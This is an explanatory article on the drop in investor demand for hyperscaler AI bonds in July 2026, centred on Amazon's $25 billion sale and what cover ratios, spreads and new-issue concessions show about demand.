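# The fall in investor demand for hyperscaler AI bonds in July 2026

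## What was reported in July 2026 and who was borrowing

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers and rents out computing power. During 2025 and 2026, the largest American hyperscalers, which had previously borrowed little for their size, began selling very large amounts of bonds to pay for artificial intelligence (AI) data centers. By July 2026, investors were still buying those bonds, but their orders had shrunk sharply relative to the amounts on offer.

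In a note dated 15 July, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, tracked the cover ratio, which is investor orders for a bond divided by the amount sold. The ratio for hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, based on order figures gathered by Bloomberg (Apollo, 2026). *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026), published in the magazine Fortune on 17 July, brought the note to a general readership. It reported that the ratio for investment-grade bonds as a whole fell by only about half a point over the same months, so most of the fall was specific to hyperscalers.

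None of the sales failed. The cover ratio is the value of orders divided by the value of bonds on offer, so a ratio above 1 means some investors get fewer bonds than they asked for. *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Amazon's $25 billion sale on 7 July had a cover ratio of 2.5, down from 3.2 at its March sale. Other tallies of the July sale are lower, because order totals change while a sale is under way. GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*, written later in July, noted that all the big AI borrowers had raised sizeable sums during the year, with no dollar sale smaller than $20 billion. Slok concluded only that investors "may need wider spreads to absorb additional hyperscaler supply", which would make borrowing more expensive for the companies.

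### How a bond works

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company that sells it, the issuer, promises to pay interest at a rate called the coupon and to repay the face value on a fixed date, the maturity. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explains in its guide *What Are Corporate Bonds?* that shareholders own part of the company and may share in its profits, while bondholders receive the same interest however profitable it becomes and have a claim ahead of shareholders if it goes bankrupt. Someone who lends to Amazon for thirty years therefore earns no more if AI proves enormously profitable and may lose money if it doesn't, so bond investors focus mainly on what could go wrong.

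Suppose a company issues a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 5%, so it pays $50 a year, while a US Treasury bond of the same maturity pays 4.2%, or $42. Investors treat the Treasury as the safest borrower in dollars, so they charge the company an extra $8 a year to lend to it instead. The difference between the two rates is called the spread, and traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Here the spread is 80 basis points. On a $25 billion bond sale, each basis point costs the borrower $2.5 million a year.

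Now suppose that, soon after the sale, investors want 5.5% to lend to the same company, while the Treasury still pays 4.2%. The old bond's coupon is fixed at $50 a year, and nobody will pay $1,000 for it when new bonds pay $55, so its price falls to about $962. A buyer at that price gets the $50 each year plus a gain of $38 at maturity, for a total return, or yield, of 5.5% a year. The SEC guide compares price and yield to the two ends of a seesaw, because one rises when the other falls. In this example the spread has widened from 80 to 130 basis points, and the first buyer has a loss even though the company has not missed a payment. The loss is only on paper for an investor who keeps the bond for the full ten years and gets the $1,000 back.

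The same rise in yield lowers the price of a longer bond more, as the SEC's *Fixed Income Investments* explains for interest rates in general. The bond in the example would fall to about $927 if it had thirty years to run instead of ten. This is one reason investors usually ask for more yield when they lend for longer. The Reuters reporter Murugaboopathy (2026) found that the median spread on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026 was 40 basis points for maturities of two to four years, 60 for five to seven years and 118 for more than twenty years.

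A large company usually divides a bond sale into tranches, each with its own maturity and yield. In June 2026, for instance, the rocket company SpaceX borrowed $25 billion in five tranches, ranging from $7 billion due in 2031 with a 5.35% coupon to $3.5 billion due in 2056 with a 6.65% coupon. Investors can order one tranche and ignore the rest, so demand within a sale can be strong at one maturity and weak at another.

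Most buyers also look at the credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to pay. The usual scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade, and those rated lower are called high-yield, or junk. Many institutions require an investment-grade rating before they may buy a bond. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* warns that a rating covers only the risk of default and does not take the bond's price into account. The first buyer in the example above could have lost money by selling early even if the bond had an excellent rating.

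### The borrowers

*Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), an article on the European Central Bank's blog, uses "hyperscaler" for five American companies: Google's owner, Alphabet; Amazon; Facebook's owner, Meta; Microsoft; and Oracle, long known for database software. They were building data centers for AI and had to pay in advance for "land, power, buildings, chips, servers, and networking gear", as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, listed them in April. For years they had paid such costs from their own profits. Until 2025, technology firms were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market, according to the business school IESE (2026).

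Four of the five hyperscalers were issuing bonds in July 2026. Amazon had sold the most, $92 billion since January, according to Gerut. Microsoft had not sold bonds since January 2017, when it raised $17 billion in connection with its purchase of LinkedIn, according to Atkins (2026) in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*. The drop in the cover ratio therefore does not measure investor demand for bonds from Microsoft, the hyperscaler with the highest credit rating.

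Some counts also include Nvidia and SpaceX. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in these data centers, sold $25 billion of bonds in June, its first bond sale in five years. SpaceX, which became an AI company when it acquired the developer xAI, also sold bonds in June, days after raising $86 billion by listing its shares on the stock market. GlobalCapital treats SpaceX as a hyperscaler, and so does S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), which lists six companies. Hardly anyone calls Nvidia a hyperscaler, but analysts often include its bonds in a wider total for AI.

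The rating agencies give these borrowers very different ratings. The table draws on GlobalCapital's list for July 2026 and, for Microsoft, on Atkins. Its last column shows the number of steps between each company's S&P rating and BB+, the highest junk rating.

| Company | Moody's | S&P | Steps above junk (S&P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | AAA | 10 |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | AA+ | 9 |
| Amazon | A1 | AA | 8 |
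| Meta | Aa3 | AA- | 7 |
| SpaceX | Baa1 | BBB+ | 3 |
| Oracle | Baa2 | BBB- | 1 |

The agencies do not always agree. Amazon has the third-highest grade at S&P but only the fifth-highest at Moody's. But both rate Meta and Amazon far above SpaceX and Oracle. PPC Land reported that S&P had lowered Oracle's rating from BBB on 9 July, eight days before the Fortune article. An average for "hyperscaler bonds" therefore mixes companies whose credit quality equals or is close to the US government's with one that S&P would rate as junk after a single further downgrade.

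Estimates of how much they had borrowed vary, partly because they cover different borrowers and types of debt. Murugaboopathy, using LSEG data, put borrowing by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at about $194 billion from January to 7 July 2026, against roughly $108 billion in the whole of 2025. Those figures add up to $302 billion, which agrees with the Bloomberg calculation in Ma's article that the same four had issued more than $300 billion since the start of 2025. Bank of America also counted $194 billion for the hyperscalers, but $270 billion for all AI-related bonds. At the end of July, Ma (2026) reported in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* that S&P's total was $225 billion for hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia. The largest reported figure was $489 billion of AI-related supply in 2026, from Goldman Sachs analysts who included loans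 and borrowers around the world (Axios, *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*, 2026).

The totals also depend on which currencies are counted. Atkins counts only the bonds the five companies sold in the US market, which came to $93.3 billion in 2025, about $15 billion less than Murugaboopathy's figure for four of them. By Atkins's count, the five sold less than $17 billion in 2024, so borrowing on this scale was still new.

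The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put the outstanding bonds of all American nonfinancial companies at $7.8 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. The $194 billion that four companies borrowed in a little over six months equals about 2.5% of that total.

### The buyers

Individuals buy few of these bonds directly. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Taking stock of US investment grade markets* (December 2025) names overseas buyers, bond funds and life insurance companies as the three most important sources of demand for US investment-grade debt. Pension funds are smaller buyers but have a strong interest in long bonds.

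Life insurers know roughly what they will owe policyholders decades from now, so they want bonds that will pay known amounts over the same decades, and they usually hold them to maturity. Regulation also pushes them towards safe borrowers by making them set aside more capital against risky ones. A forty-year bond from Amazon suits them on both counts. According to Cook (2025), in *Keeping Promises, Fueling Growth Through Life Insurers’ Investments*, from the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade body, American life insurers own $3.4 trillion of corporate bonds. Investment-grade debt made up 95% of the bonds in their general accounts at the end of 2024, and about 40% of their bonds had at least twenty years to run when they bought them.

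Pension funds that promise a fixed pension resemble insurers, because they too owe known payments far in the future. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) finds that funds whose pensions depend on what members' contributions have earned generally hold shorter bonds and focus more on yield. It also shows that domestic pension funds hold only about 4% of corporate bonds across the United States, the euro area and Japan. That figure understates their importance, since many invest heavily abroad. Duquerroy and colleagues observed strong demand for hyperscaler bonds from euro-area pension funds and insurers, and suggest that such investors may see the debt as an alternative to some safe-haven securities.

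Investors can withdraw their money from bond funds at short notice, so fund managers care about the price of a bond next month as well as the payment in thirty years. The OECD describes bond funds as more sensitive to price than insurers or pension funds. J.P. Morgan Asset Management found a correlation of about 65% between mutual funds' returns and the flows of money into them since 2021. A fund whose bonds have lost value may therefore also have less new money to buy more. Funds that track an index, by contrast, buy roughly in proportion to each borrower's share of the index, without judging whether the spread is generous.

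"Overseas buyers" are investors of every type who are based abroad, including Japanese and Taiwanese investors and foreign central banks. According to the OECD, foreign investors hold 31% of corporate bonds in the three markets it covers, more than any other group. They want a dollar bond to yield more than they can earn at home, often after paying to hedge against a fall in the dollar. A spread that is wide enough for a US investor may therefore be too narrow for a Japanese one.

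The OECD places insurers among the less price-sensitive investors, yet J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that flows into American life insurers had a correlation of around 80% with market yields, higher than for any other group it examined. Both may be right, because insurers can offer savers better terms on annuities (contracts that pay a regular income) when yields are high. That may bring in more money to invest, even if insurers are not choosy about the price of any particular bond. The correlation cannot show whether insurers are responding to price or simply have more to invest, but it does suggest that even the steadiest buyers of long hyperscaler bonds had more money to lend when yields were higher.

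## How a bond sale collects orders, shown on Amazon's sale of 7 July

Large American companies usually sell investment-grade bonds in a single day. Amazon's $25 billion sale on Tuesday 7 July 2026 followed the usual steps, and journalists reported most of them as they happened. The news site Investing.com published *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) at 7:55 a.m. Its last update to the article, at 2:40 p.m., listed the final spread on every tranche.

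### The announcement and the first price

A company selling bonds usually hires banks, known as underwriters, to collect orders from investors, advise on the price and distribute the bonds. The list of orders the banks collect is called the order book. Amazon hired Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

Most investors hear about a sale only on the day. Gerut reported that Bank of America called Amazon's sale a "surprise". After a run of technology bond sales in autumn 2025, *US IG Wrap* (Hoffman and Laniyan), a weekly market report from the news service 9fin, quoted an investor who complained that these companies "don't speak to banks before they announce". Secrecy probably helps the borrower, because investors who knew a huge sale was coming could sell the company's older bonds first and push up its yields. But it leaves fund managers only a few hours to decide how much to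 buy and where to find the cash.

Bloomberg's Smith and Gambale (2026) reported the first details in *Amazon seeks to raise at least US$25 bil from bond sale*. They wrote that the company wanted at least $25 billion, in as many as eight tranches of 3 to 40 years, and might borrow more if demand allowed. The banks had also given investors a first indication of the price, which traders call initial price talk or guidance. For the longest bond, due in 2066, it was about 145 basis points above Treasuries.

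The banks underwriting a sale typically make this first offer at a spread well above the one they expect to end with, according to *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026). A high spread brings in orders early, builds momentum and lowers the risk that the company fails to sell all its bonds.

The July guidance was high even allowing for that habit. In *Amazon returns to the bond market*, Liz Hoffman (2026) noted that guidance on the longest bonds was higher than in Amazon's March sale, although spreads for blue-chip borrowers had narrowed since then. Before they had counted any orders, the banks therefore seem to have expected Amazon to pay more.

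### Orders, tightening and final terms

Investors then tell the banks how much of each tranche they want, and they can attach conditions. For example, a pension fund might order $200 million of the 2066 bond only if the spread stays at or above 135 basis points. Investors can reduce or withdraw an order until the banks set the final terms.

On 7 July the order book peaked at $62 billion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (*Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*, Transport Topics, 2026). With that many orders, the banks cut the spread on offer, a step known as tightening. The spread on the 2066 bond fell from 145 basis points to 125. On a tranche of $2.25 billion, the cut saves Amazon $4.5 million a year, or $180 million over the bond's forty years.

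The lower spread also drove some investors away. Final orders came to almost $41 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*, so they had fallen by about a third from their peak. Amazon kept the sale at $25 billion, and the banks fixed the terms.

The table shows the result. The amounts and coupons come from Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Amazon, and the spreads from the Investing.com article.

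| Year due | Amount | Coupon | Spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $0.75 billion | floating | 58 basis points over SOFR |
| 2029 | $3.5 billion | 4.60% | 40 basis points |
| 2031 | $4.25 billion | 4.80% | 55 basis points |
| 2033 | $3 billion | 5.10% | 70 basis points |
| 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.30% | 80 basis points |
| 2046 | $2.75 billion | 6.00% | 100 basis points |
| 2056 | $4 billion | 6.10% | 110 basis points |
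| 2066 | $2.25 billion | 6.25% | 125 basis points |

The small floating-rate tranche pays interest that moves with SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight. Amazon will pay about $1.3 billion of interest a year on the other seven tranches. Their average spread, weighted by size, is 80 basis points, which accounts for about $194 million of that interest. The other 85% or so is what the US government would have paid to borrow the same money, so a change in investors' opinion of Amazon affects only a small part of the cost.

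The bonds are unsecured, meaning no particular building or chip backs them. An Amazon spokesperson said the money would go to corporate purposes, including future capital spending and repaying debt as it falls due (Sophia, Anand and Singh, 2026, *Amazon aims to raise USD 25 billion from bond sale*). Buyers were lending to Amazon as a whole, including its shops and existing cloud business, so their repayment would not depend on the earnings of any one data center.

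### Two cover ratios for one sale

The cover ratio came out differently at the two stages of the sale:

cover ratio = orders / amount sold

Orders peaked at $62 billion for $25 billion of bonds, or about 2.5 times the amount on sale. They ended at $41 billion, or about 1.6 times. Some reports round the final orders to $40 billion, which also gives 1.6. *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, and *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) both give the peak and final totals and link the drop to the lower spread.

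The Fortune article of 17 July gives two figures that seem to conflict. Ma reported orders of 2.5 times the size of Amazon's sale, but also cited Apollo's ratio of less than 2 for hyperscalers in July. They can both be right if the first figure counts peak orders and the second counts final ones. This explanation is not certain, because Apollo's ratio covers the whole group. But Slok wrote his note only eight days after Amazon's sale, and a ratio of 2.5 for a sale that large would be hard to reconcile with an average below 2.

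Some comparisons with March also mix peak and final ratios. Gerut and Ma both compared July's peak of 2.5 with 3.2 in March, but 3.2 was the March sale's final ratio, according to GlobalCapital. Murugaboopathy compared July's final ratio of 1.6 with 3.4, which matches the $126 billion of orders for $37 billion of bonds that Treasury & Risk (2026) reported in March. The peak ratio fell by about a quarter, from 3.4 to 2.5, and the final ratio fell by half, from 3.2 to 1.6. Amazon attracted fewer orders per dollar of bonds in July and kept a smaller share of them when the banks lowered the spread.

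The ratio depends on the amount sold as much as on the orders, and the company chooses that amount. If Amazon had used its option to borrow more and sold $30 billion, the same $41 billion of orders would have produced a ratio of 1.4. Very large borrowers therefore tend to look weak on this measure even when they attract large orders. GlobalCapital said that an order book of $41 billion would be a triumph for most companies.

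### Why investors dropped out

Investors can buy Amazon's older bonds in the secondary market, so a new bond has to offer extra spread, called the new-issue concession. Each time the banks tighten the price, the concession shrinks and some investors lose their reason to take part. A banker told Hoffman and Laniyan in November 2025 that as the price approaches fair value, "investors get more price sensitive and they jump out".

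He was talking about Amazon's $15 billion sale in November, which attracted about $80 billion of orders and lost roughly half of them. It still ended with orders for more than 2.5 times the amount sold, because it had started with more than five times. The July sale lost a smaller share of its orders, a third, but it had started with far fewer relative to the amount sold.

Hotchkiss and colleagues measured how quickly orders usually disappear. For 2,955 investment-grade bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023, they compared the peak order book at the first spread with the final order book at the final spread. They then calculated the elasticity of demand:

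elasticity = percentage change in orders / change in spread, in percentage points

The average was about 79, which means that a typical sale lost about 0.8% of its orders for each basis point of tightening, so a cut of 20 basis points would remove about 16%. Amazon's sale lost 34% of its orders. All eight of its tranches ended below the first guidance, and if the 20 basis points on the 2066 bond were typical of them, its orders fell about twice as fast per basis point as the average in that sample. The comparison is rough because the reported order totals cover the whole sale and the tranches may have differed a lot.

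High elasticity helps Amazon in one respect, because a small increase in the spread brings many investors back. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that borrowers facing more elastic demand paid smaller concessions, other things being equal. The investors who withdrew $21 billion of orders from Amazon's sale had placed them at the first spread. An extra 20 basis points on the $25 billion would have cost Amazon $50 million a year, while its operations had generated $148.5 billion of cash over the previous twelve months, by Gerut's account. On this reading, investors rejected the price but were still willing to lend to the company.

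That reading assumes investors meant their first orders, but some probably didn't. Investors know that the first guidance is too generous to last, and they risk nothing by ordering at 145 basis points if they can cancel at 125. The peak total may therefore include orders that investors were never likely to keep, so final orders are the better guide to what they would accept.

### Allocation and inflated orders

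Once the terms are final, the banks decide who gets the bonds. Amazon had $41 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds, so investors received on average 61 cents of bonds for each dollar they ordered. When orders exceed the bonds on sale, the banks do not have to give every investor the same share and can, for example, favor those who are likely to keep the bonds.

The banks also have reasons to favor their own good customers. New bonds often rise in price on their first day, so investors can profit from being allocated them. *Institutional allocations in the primary market for corporate bonds* (Nikolova, Wang and Wu, 2020) used insurers' transactions from 2002 to 2014 to study who benefited, and estimated the first-day profits from allocations at $41 billion. Investors earned more when they seemed to have given the banks useful information about demand, and this link was stronger for investors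 who had traded a lot with the underwriters before. The data predate hyperscalers' borrowing on this scale, but the banks still have the same discretion.

Investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Suppose a hundred funds each want $250 million of a $25 billion sale, so their combined demand equals the amount on offer. If each expects to receive a third of its order, each asks for $750 million, the order book reaches $75 billion and the cover ratio is 3. Every fund then gets the $250 million it wanted.

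Now suppose the same funds expect to receive two thirds of what they order. Each asks for $375 million, so the order book is $37.5 billion and the ratio halves to 1.5, although no fund wants fewer bonds.

Inflating an order is risky when demand turns out weak. A fund that wanted $100 million of Amazon's July bonds, and ordered $300 million because it expected to receive a third of its order, would have received about $183 million at the average allocation. It would then have to keep more Amazon debt than it planned or sell the surplus, perhaps at a loss. After that, a sensible manager orders closer to the true amount next time. Padding therefore shrinks when investors expect a sale to go badly, and the cover ratio falls by more than real demand does. The published totals don't separate padding from real orders, so nobody outside the banks can say how much of Amazon's decline came from reduced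 padding.

Orders also depend on how much the borrower offers to pay, so even a desperate company can attract a lot of them. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) gives the example of the retailer Nordstrom, which borrowed $600 million at 8.75% in April 2020, when the pandemic had closed all its shops. That was its highest bond yield since before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors ordered $6 billion, a cover ratio of 10. The bond's spread fell by more than 100 basis points within a day of trading, which suggests that Nordstrom had paid far more than it needed to.

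Hotchkiss and colleagues saw the same pattern across the market during the COVID-19 crisis, when cover ratios were exceptionally high while companies were selling bonds unusually cheaply. They suggest that banks wanted a larger buffer of orders because a single investor pulling out could have pushed the price down sharply.

A cover ratio therefore means little without the concession. Nordstrom had a high ratio and a very high concession, while a popular borrower in a calm market might have a high ratio and almost no concession. Amazon's July sale had a low ratio even though its final terms included a large concession. Together, these are much better evidence of weak demand than the ratio alone, because padding cannot explain why Amazon had to pay more.

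The concession also changes who places the orders. Siani found that about 20% of buyers in new bond sales resell within days. By her estimate, one extra basis point of concession raises orders from these short-term investors by 7% and orders from long-term investors by 3%. Both figures are several times larger than the 0.8% that Hotchkiss and colleagues' average implies. Siani infers her numbers from a model of the market, using days on which other companies happened to sell many bonds, while Hotchkiss and colleagues compare two order totals for the same bond. The exact sizes are uncertain, but if Siani is right about the difference between the two groups, a borrower that offers a larger concession gets a larger share of its orders from investors who plan to resell soon.

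SpaceX may have had that problem in June. Investors placed final orders of around $73 billion for its $25 billion of bonds, a cover ratio of 2.9, which was much higher than Amazon's a month later. But the bonds then weakened against Treasuries, which suggested that some buyers had sold quickly, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Star's *Big tech tests bond market capacity* (2026).

### First trading and the reaction that day

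After allocation, investors can trade the new bonds with one another. The banks want the price to hold, since buyers who lose money on the first day are less likely to order next time. Banks sometimes allocate more bonds than the company is selling and then buy back the difference over the following days, which supports the price if investors are selling.

Amazon offered buyers a larger concession than usual, meaning extra yield over its outstanding debt. Gerut reported 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds, and The Star gave a range of 12 to 22 basis points for the whole sale. *AI融资狂潮降温？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, puts the average concession on investment-grade bonds in 2026 at about 4 basis points. Amazon therefore paid about three to five and a half times the average, even though it is rated far above most companies in that market.

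If the 2066 bond's final spread of 125 basis points included a concession of about 20, comparable Amazon debt was trading at a spread of about 105. The first guidance of 145 therefore offered investors about 40 basis points extra. During the day the banks tightened the spread by 20 basis points, which left Amazon paying the remaining 20 or so.

Older hyperscaler bonds also lost value. Bank of America's figures, in Gerut's article, show hyperscaler spreads widening by 6 to 15 basis points that day, while Treasury yields also rose. The effect on Amazon's own debt was larger. Sage Advisory, an investment firm, told Murugaboopathy that the sale had widened the spread on a 30-year Amazon bond issued earlier in the year by about 20 basis points. A move of that size lowers the price of a 30-year bond by a little under 3%, before any change in Treasury yields.

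Older bonds have to match the yield on nearly identical new ones, and some funds sell older technology bonds to make room for the new issue. A buyer on 7 July who hoped to profit from the concession may have found most of it gone, because the older bonds had fallen in price and the new ones had not risen. Sage added that spreads had eventually stabilized and recovered modestly after each earlier jumbo sale.

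Bank of America judged Amazon's sale to be the weakest overall performance by a hyperscaler's new issue since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. "Investors are pushing back," its analysts wrote, but they thought the pushback was not yet too significant, since investors mostly expected the heavy spending and demand was still robust. Bank of America arranges bond sales for large companies, but it was not one of the four banks running this one, so it had no direct reason to flatter the result. The terms of the sale fit both judgments: Amazon raised all the money it had asked for in a single day, at 40 to 125 basis points above US government yields on its fixed-rate bonds, but it paid a concession that a borrower with its ratings would not normally need to pay.

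Amazon also tried to limit worries about further borrowing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the sale met the company's dollar funding needs for 2026, and that any further dollar bonds that year would be "opportunistic", meaning sold only if conditions were attractive. Investors could take this as a reason to buy on 7 July, since Amazon was less likely to offer a cheaper dollar bond a few weeks later. Bank of America, however, expected the sale to "inject even more uncertainty" into forecasts of hyperscaler borrowing. Amazon had just surprised the market with $25 billion of bonds and could presumably do so again.

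Bloomberg had limited the signal to borrowing in dollars, but several outlets, including SiliconANGLE and Stanciuc, wrote that Amazon did not plan to borrow again in 2026. Bloomberg's narrower version proved correct when Amazon held its first sterling bond sale in September. The Reuters reporter Bahceli described it as Amazon's first bond sale since July.

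## How the cover ratio fell from February to July 2026

Demand was strong before the heavy borrowing of 2026. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, orders peaked at about $125 billion, or roughly $4.20 for each dollar of bonds. That was the largest order book for any company until Oracle's in February 2026, according to *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand*, a blog post from the bond investment firm TwentyFour Asset Management.

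The table compares that sale with the large dollar sales of 2026 up to Amazon's in July. Peak ratios and final ratios are not comparable with each other. A dash means that news reports gave only the peak ratio for that sale.

| Date | Company | Amount sold | Peak orders | Peak ratio | Final orders | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 | – | – |
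| 2 February 2026 | Oracle | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2 | – | – |
| 9 February | Alphabet | $20 billion | over $100 billion | over 5.0 | – | – |
| 10 March | Amazon | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 | $119 billion | 3.2 |
| 30 April | Meta | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 | – | – |
| Mid-June | Nvidia | $25 billion | up to $85 billion | 3.4 | – | – |
| 23 June | SpaceX | $25 billion | almost $90 billion | 3.6 | $73 billion | 2.9 |
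| 7 July | Amazon | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | $41 billion | 1.6 |

The figures for Nvidia and SpaceX come from Treasury & Risk (2026), and both of Amazon's final totals come from GlobalCapital. The list for 2026 is probably complete, because its seven sales add up to $182 billion, matching 金融界's total for the dollar investment-grade bonds these six companies had sold by 8 July. The same article calls Amazon's July sale the year's seventh technology sale of $25 billion or more. That count is correct only if it includes Alphabet's sale, which reaches $25 billion only when the sterling and Swiss franc bonds Alphabet sold that same month are added.

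Only the peak column has enough figures to show a trend. The ratio was about 5 in February, stayed between 3.4 and 3.8 from March to June, and dropped to 2.5 with Amazon's sale in July. Two smaller sales in autumn 2025 also had higher ratios than any sale from March to July 2026. Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) reported that Oracle borrowed $18 billion in September against peak orders of nearly $88 billion, which gives a ratio of 4.9. Amazon's $15 billion sale that November reached 5.3. SpaceX's ratio in late June 2026 was slightly higher than Amazon's in March, so the decline was not steady.

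Five of the seven sales in 2026 were for exactly $25 billion, so differences in size cannot explain the decline. Peak orders for these five sales fell from $129 billion for Oracle in February to $96 billion for Meta in April, about $85 billion to $90 billion for Nvidia and SpaceX in June, and $62 billion for Amazon in July, less than half the February amount.

### February was a high starting point

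Oracle sold its bonds as investors' worries about its debt were easing. That debt had traded like junk bonds for weeks because investors feared that the company's AI spending would not pay off for years, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). On Sunday 1 February, Oracle announced that it would raise about $25 billion during the year by selling equity, in addition to borrowing. Equity helps lenders because the company doesn't have to repay it.

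TwentyFour Asset Management attributed the earlier high spreads more to uncertainty about how much Oracle would borrow than to the state of its business. After Oracle gave a figure, spreads on its existing bonds fell by about 30 basis points, which is rare for a borrower that large. The record orders arrived the next day. Oracle's stock, however, fell to a nine-month low, as IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026) reported.

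Oracle also paid investors a higher spread than it had in September 2025. The spread on its longest bond, due in 40 years, was 195 basis points, down from initial guidance of about 225, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). The 40-year bond it sold in September 2025 had a spread of 137 basis points. Oracle's peak cover ratio rose from 4.9 to 5.2 between the two sales, but because the spread also rose by 58 basis points, the larger ratio doesn't show that investors had become more willing to lend to Oracle on the same terms.

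Alphabet's sale a week later is better evidence of strong demand in February. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026) put the spread on Alphabet's 40-year bond at 95 basis points, less than half of Oracle's, yet Alphabet's peak cover ratio was almost the same. S&P rated Alphabet seven steps above Oracle at the time. Investors were competing for a safe borrower's bonds even at a narrow spread, as well as for the wider spread on a weaker borrower's bonds.

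Alphabet had been expected to borrow $15 billion but took $20 billion after seeing the orders, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). At $15 billion, its cover ratio would have been 6.7. Amazon planned to borrow $25–30 billion in March and took $37 billion. SpaceX borrowed $25 billion in June, the top of its $20–25 billion range. Amazon did not increase its $25 billion sale in July. The published ratios therefore probably understate how much demand weakened, because the companies with the most orders also increased their bond sales the most, which lowered their ratios.

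### The same companies compared over time

Amazon sold dollar bonds in both March and July, so comparing the two sales holds the borrower constant. Peak orders fell by half, from $126 billion to $62 billion, and the cover ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.5, even though the July sale was about a third smaller. If peak orders had stayed at their March level, the ratio would have risen to 5.0. Final orders fell by about two thirds.

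If Amazon had sold only $25 billion of bonds in March, its orders would also have produced a cover ratio of 5.0, about the same as in February. Much of the apparent drop between February and March may therefore come from the exceptional size of Amazon's sale. In dollars, orders were still near their record in March and clearly lower by the end of April.

General market conditions do not seem to explain Amazon's weaker result in July, because they were worse in March. The day before Amazon's March sale, the war in the Middle East had shut the market for new US bonds entirely and oil prices had jumped 30%, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Amazon also had to compete with a $16 billion sale by the industrial company Honeywell. Companies sold a record $66 billion of new dollar bonds on the day of Amazon's sale, according to MUFG's *Corporate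 Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026).

The turmoil may have helped Amazon, though. Robert Tipp of the investment firm PGIM told Treasury & Risk in March that rising yields gave investors another reason to move from government bonds into corporate ones. Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents Investment Management added that Amazon was too strong a borrower for its sale to represent demand for credit in general. Some of the March orders may have come from investors who wanted a safe investment and had no particular interest in AI.

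Amazon's cover ratio based on peak orders fell over three sales, from 5.3 in November 2025 to 3.4 in March 2026 and then 2.5. The ratio based on final orders rose from a little over 2.5 in November to 3.2 in March, then fell to 1.6. The two ratios moved in opposite directions between November and March because the November sale lost about half its orders as the banks cut the spread, while the March sale lost only about 6%.

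Meta's peak cover ratio slipped only from 4.2 in October to 3.8 in April, but nearly all six April tranches had higher spreads than the October bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Higher spreads normally attract more orders, so the drop in the ratio probably understates the loss of demand. Investors were already showing signs of fatigue ten weeks before Amazon's July sale.

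### Which companies sold in which month

The February and July figures are for different borrowers, Oracle and Alphabet in February and Amazon in July. The peak ratio fell by 2.6 points, from about 5.1 for the February sales combined to about 2.5 for Amazon's July sale. Amazon's own ratio fell by 0.9 points between March and July, about a third of that difference. The other 1.7 points are the gap between the February sales and Amazon's March sale, which could reflect the change of borrower, the size of the March sale or a real loss of demand. The change of borrower could therefore explain up to two thirds of the fall in the peak ratio, but it probably explains less because the March sale was large.

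Credit quality alone does not explain the pattern. Oracle had the lowest rating in the table but the highest ratio, while Amazon's rating was well above those of Oracle and SpaceX. Investors' views of each company's plans, and how many of its bonds they already held, may have mattered more. When Alphabet returned in August, its order book suggested that demand had recovered "at least for the strongest names", according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). The July ratio might have been higher if Alphabet, rather than Amazon, had sold bonds early that month.

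### How Apollo built its series

Apollo's cover ratios, nearly 5 in February and below 2 in July, have the same problem. Apollo used Bloomberg data and defined the ratio tranche by tranche, but it did not explain how it combined the tranches into one figure, which companies it included, or whether it used peak or final orders.

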